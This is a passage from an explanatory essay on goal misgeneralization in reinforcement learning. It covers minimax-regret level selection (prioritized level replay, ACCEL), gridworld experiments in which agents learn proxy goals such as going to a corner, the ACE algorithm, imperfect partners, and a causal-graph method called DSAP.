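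The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but one has the cheese behind the left door and the other behind the right, and the agent can open only one door. No policy is right in both, so some regret is unavoidable on the worst mix of the two. Once regret on other levels is below that amount, training gives the agent no incentive to reduce it further. The agent in CoinRun has the same limited view whenever the coin is off the screen.

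The experimenters couldn't search every mix of levels in real training, so they used two existing approximations. The simpler one is a version of *prioritized level replay*.

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the ordinary generator and let the current agent play them, without training on the results.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
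3. In other rounds, draw levels from the store, train the agent on them and update the estimates.

As the agent learns to do well on a stored level, its regret there falls and another level takes its place. The second method, called ACCEL, also randomly edits the levels the agent has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so one useful level can yield many similar ones.

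### Three gridworlds

The experimenters built three small maze games, each with one generator for mostly ordinary levels and another for mostly distinguishing levels. They varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in the mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and added runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels. Their baseline was *domain randomization*, which trains on levels drawn from the fixed mix.

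| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share at which the baseline generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese at a random spot | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the dish game, the generator picks one random square and puts both objects there. The square is a common cause of the two positions, so this is confounding in the strict sense. The experimenters also repeated the dish six times in the agent's input to encourage reliance on it. The baseline still needed fewer distinguishing levels here than in the corner game, where the proxy is a fixed place.

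The baseline played about 1.6 million levels in the corner game, by a rough count from the published settings. At $\alpha = 1\%$, about 16,000 of those levels had the cheese placed at random, and the agent still misgeneralized. It had plenty of examples, but the other 99% of its training kept rewarding it for going to the corner.

The regret-based methods did better. In the corner game, all of them produced correct generalization when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, and some did so at lower shares. Counts of the training levels show that this happened because, in most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the mix. The experimenters also confirmed that the agents with low scores were still competent, since they still reached the corner or the dish. Choosing levels by regret roughly doubled the length of a training run.

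Every method had trouble when distinguishing levels were rare enough, except the most powerful combination, ACCEL with an *oracle*. The oracle is a program that calculates the best possible reward for each level exactly. This combination worked in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. However, it is unrealistic because few real tasks would allow such a calculation. For keys and chests, the oracle compares 21,600 possible orders of collection.

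Even a good average score can hide failures. The experimenters tested individual agents from the corner game, each on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents failed to get the cheese when it was on particular squares, although they could get it from others.

### Why keys and chests went wrong

Without the oracle, the methods estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average score on a level from its best score there. This works if the agent occasionally finds the right behaviour by chance. For example, a mouse may reach misplaced cheese by accident, and that one success raises the level's estimated regret enough to make the level worth repeating.

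With 10 keys and 3 chests, such accidents are much rarer, because the agent must find several scarce chests quickly. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate treats its poor score as nearly the best possible. The following numbers are invented.

| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
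| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An adversary would choose the first level if it had the true figures, but the second if it had the estimates. In the actual runs, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the baseline on this game. ACCEL multiplies levels by editing them, which seems to have hurt its performance here because it multiplied the wrong ones.

This game also shows that changing a feature from one fixed value to another is different from varying it during training. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests performed worse on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests.

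### New levels without new rewards

The methods described so far need a correct reward in the unusual levels. Armstrong and colleagues trained a coin-seeking agent, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), without one. It first learned on ordinary levels which situations gave a reward. Then it explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved images of the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm derived its two candidate reward functions by comparing these images with those from the ordinary levels.

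Once a person had chosen between the two functions, the agent needed only 100,000 further training steps, 0.05% of the ordinary agent's 200 million. A second version skipped this choice and maximised the average of the two functions, so it tried both to get the coin and to reach the right-hand end. It got 65.42% of the coins, compared with 59% for the ordinary agent and 72% for the version that used the person's choice.

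The result is encouraging, but outsiders can't easily check it because the algorithm is proprietary. Armstrong and one of his co-authors work for Aligned AI Limited, so at least these two have an evident commercial interest in the algorithm's success. Based on results from one game, they suggest that it could scale to solve goal misgeneralization fully.

### Partners who are sometimes wrong

For the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres, the feature to vary is the partner's rule. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training with a wider range of partners, and Shah and colleagues repeated the proposal as a way to make the agent selective about whom it copies. Neither team reports training an agent with such partners, though Shah and colleagues tried more varied training on CoinRun.

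In the sphere game's invented scores, a perfect follower earns 20 points over 20 visits with an expert and −18 with an anti-expert, while a careful experimenter could earn at least 10 without help. If one partner in a hundred in such a run were an anti-expert, an agent that followed everyone would lose about 0.28 points per episode, or 1.4% of the expert's score. A comparable loss was enough to change the CoinRun agent.

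But the CoinRun agent only had to walk to a coin it could see, whereas the cultural transmission agent would have to work out a hidden order from its penalties, which it failed to do when left alone. Training with anti-experts might therefore teach it only to stand still when penalties mount, which would avoid the loss of 18 points but score nothing. The kind of bad partner also matters, because an agent that had learned to ignore random bots might ignore the useful information in an anti-expert's path.

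### Adjusting for a hidden common cause

One could also try to correct for a common cause instead of varying it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP* (2026), apply this idea to *goal-conditioned* learning, in which the agent receives a description of the goal along with its view of the world. They suppose that a hidden variable affects both the state of the world and the goal. In their example, a robot arm learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a ball. The object's shape changes both what the robot observes and what counts as success.

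The textbook way to correct for a common cause is to look at each of its values separately and then average the results. This is impossible if the variable is hidden, so Wang and colleagues instead learn a causal graph of which parts of the world affect which others from one step to the next. Their agent uses this graph to filter out irrelevant parts of the state, and the policy also receives the graph as an input.

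Their agent succeeded 90% to 97% of the time on three altered robot tasks. The best competing method was well behind on wiping a table, at about 82%. It was only three to five points behind on lifting and stacking, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

The method adds little for CoinRun because it gives the agent its goal as an input, so the agent never has to infer from rewards whether to seek the coin or the end of the level. Its proof that the graph can be learned also assumes faithfulness, which the CoinRun training levels violate. The sphere game has a real hidden common cause, but Wang and colleagues tested the method only on a game about changing the colours of linked nodes and on a set of robot tasks. They also use "confounder" loosely. For the wiping task, they increased the table's friction to make it harder to wipe, which looks more like changing a fixed feature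 than changing a common cause of the state and the goal.

### Features that nobody thought to vary

Varying a feature in training helps only if someone thinks of that feature. The CoinRun experimenters knew that the coin had always been at the end because they had put it there. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating every relevant kind of variety as a core difficulty, and point out that people often fail at it even for image classifiers. In ordinary use, a system's surroundings have too many fixed features for anyone to list, such as the absence of a major war.

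Minimax-regret training reduces this problem, since designers don't have to know the proxy or recognise a distinguishing level, but they still have to build a generator that can produce one. The method did not prevent the failure when distinguishing levels were absent and ACCEL's edits could not create them. It did once the edits could introduce such levels, for instance by moving the cheese, but someone had to make the cheese's position adjustable. The reward also has to be correct in the strange levels the search finds, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

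Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping many different functions that all fit the training data and consulting a person whenever the functions disagree. In CoinRun, one function might send the agent to the coin and another to the end of the level, so the first level with a moved coin would trigger a question even if no one had foreseen the change. The drawback is that some function will disagree with the others on almost any input, so a system that acts only when they all agree may hardly ever act.

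### What a successful fix shows about the diagram

Even if varying the right feature makes the failure disappear, the diagram could still be wrong. Placing the coin at random removes every arrow into its position at once, so the result would be the same whether the end of the level determined where the coin went or the layout determined both. The 2% runs therefore support the claim that the fixed gap mattered, but they can't show what had kept it fixed, which we know from the generator's rules instead.

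Varying the coin's position in training also can't show which proxy the agent had been using. The CoinRun agent's actor moved right while its critic assigned high value to the wall, and placing the coin in the middle of a level penalises both proxies.

Variety may have helped in the 2% runs mainly by teaching the agent to recognise coins in more places. Randomly placed coins appear against new backgrounds, next to platforms and monsters instead of the end wall, and in the published CoinRun model, the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on their surroundings. A control could distinguish this from the diagram's explanation by keeping every coin at the end of the level but varying the scenery around it in the same share of levels. If the agent then followed moved coins at test, recognition would have been the obstacle. If it still ran past them, the diagram's explanation would be the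 better one.

Failed fixes need the same caution. In the corner game, the baseline still misgeneralized when the cheese's position was varied in 1% of training. The diagram correctly showed that the position had been fixed, but 1% was too little variation. Someone who had tried only that share might have wrongly ruled out the cheese's position.

One could instead test a causal graph by giving the agent a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues gave their agent a deliberately altered graph, its success at lifting fell from about 95% to 77%. Because their agent uses its graph, this tests the graph more directly than adding variety to training does. However, a wrong graph may do harm simply by feeding noise into the policy, which is part of their own explanation for the drop.
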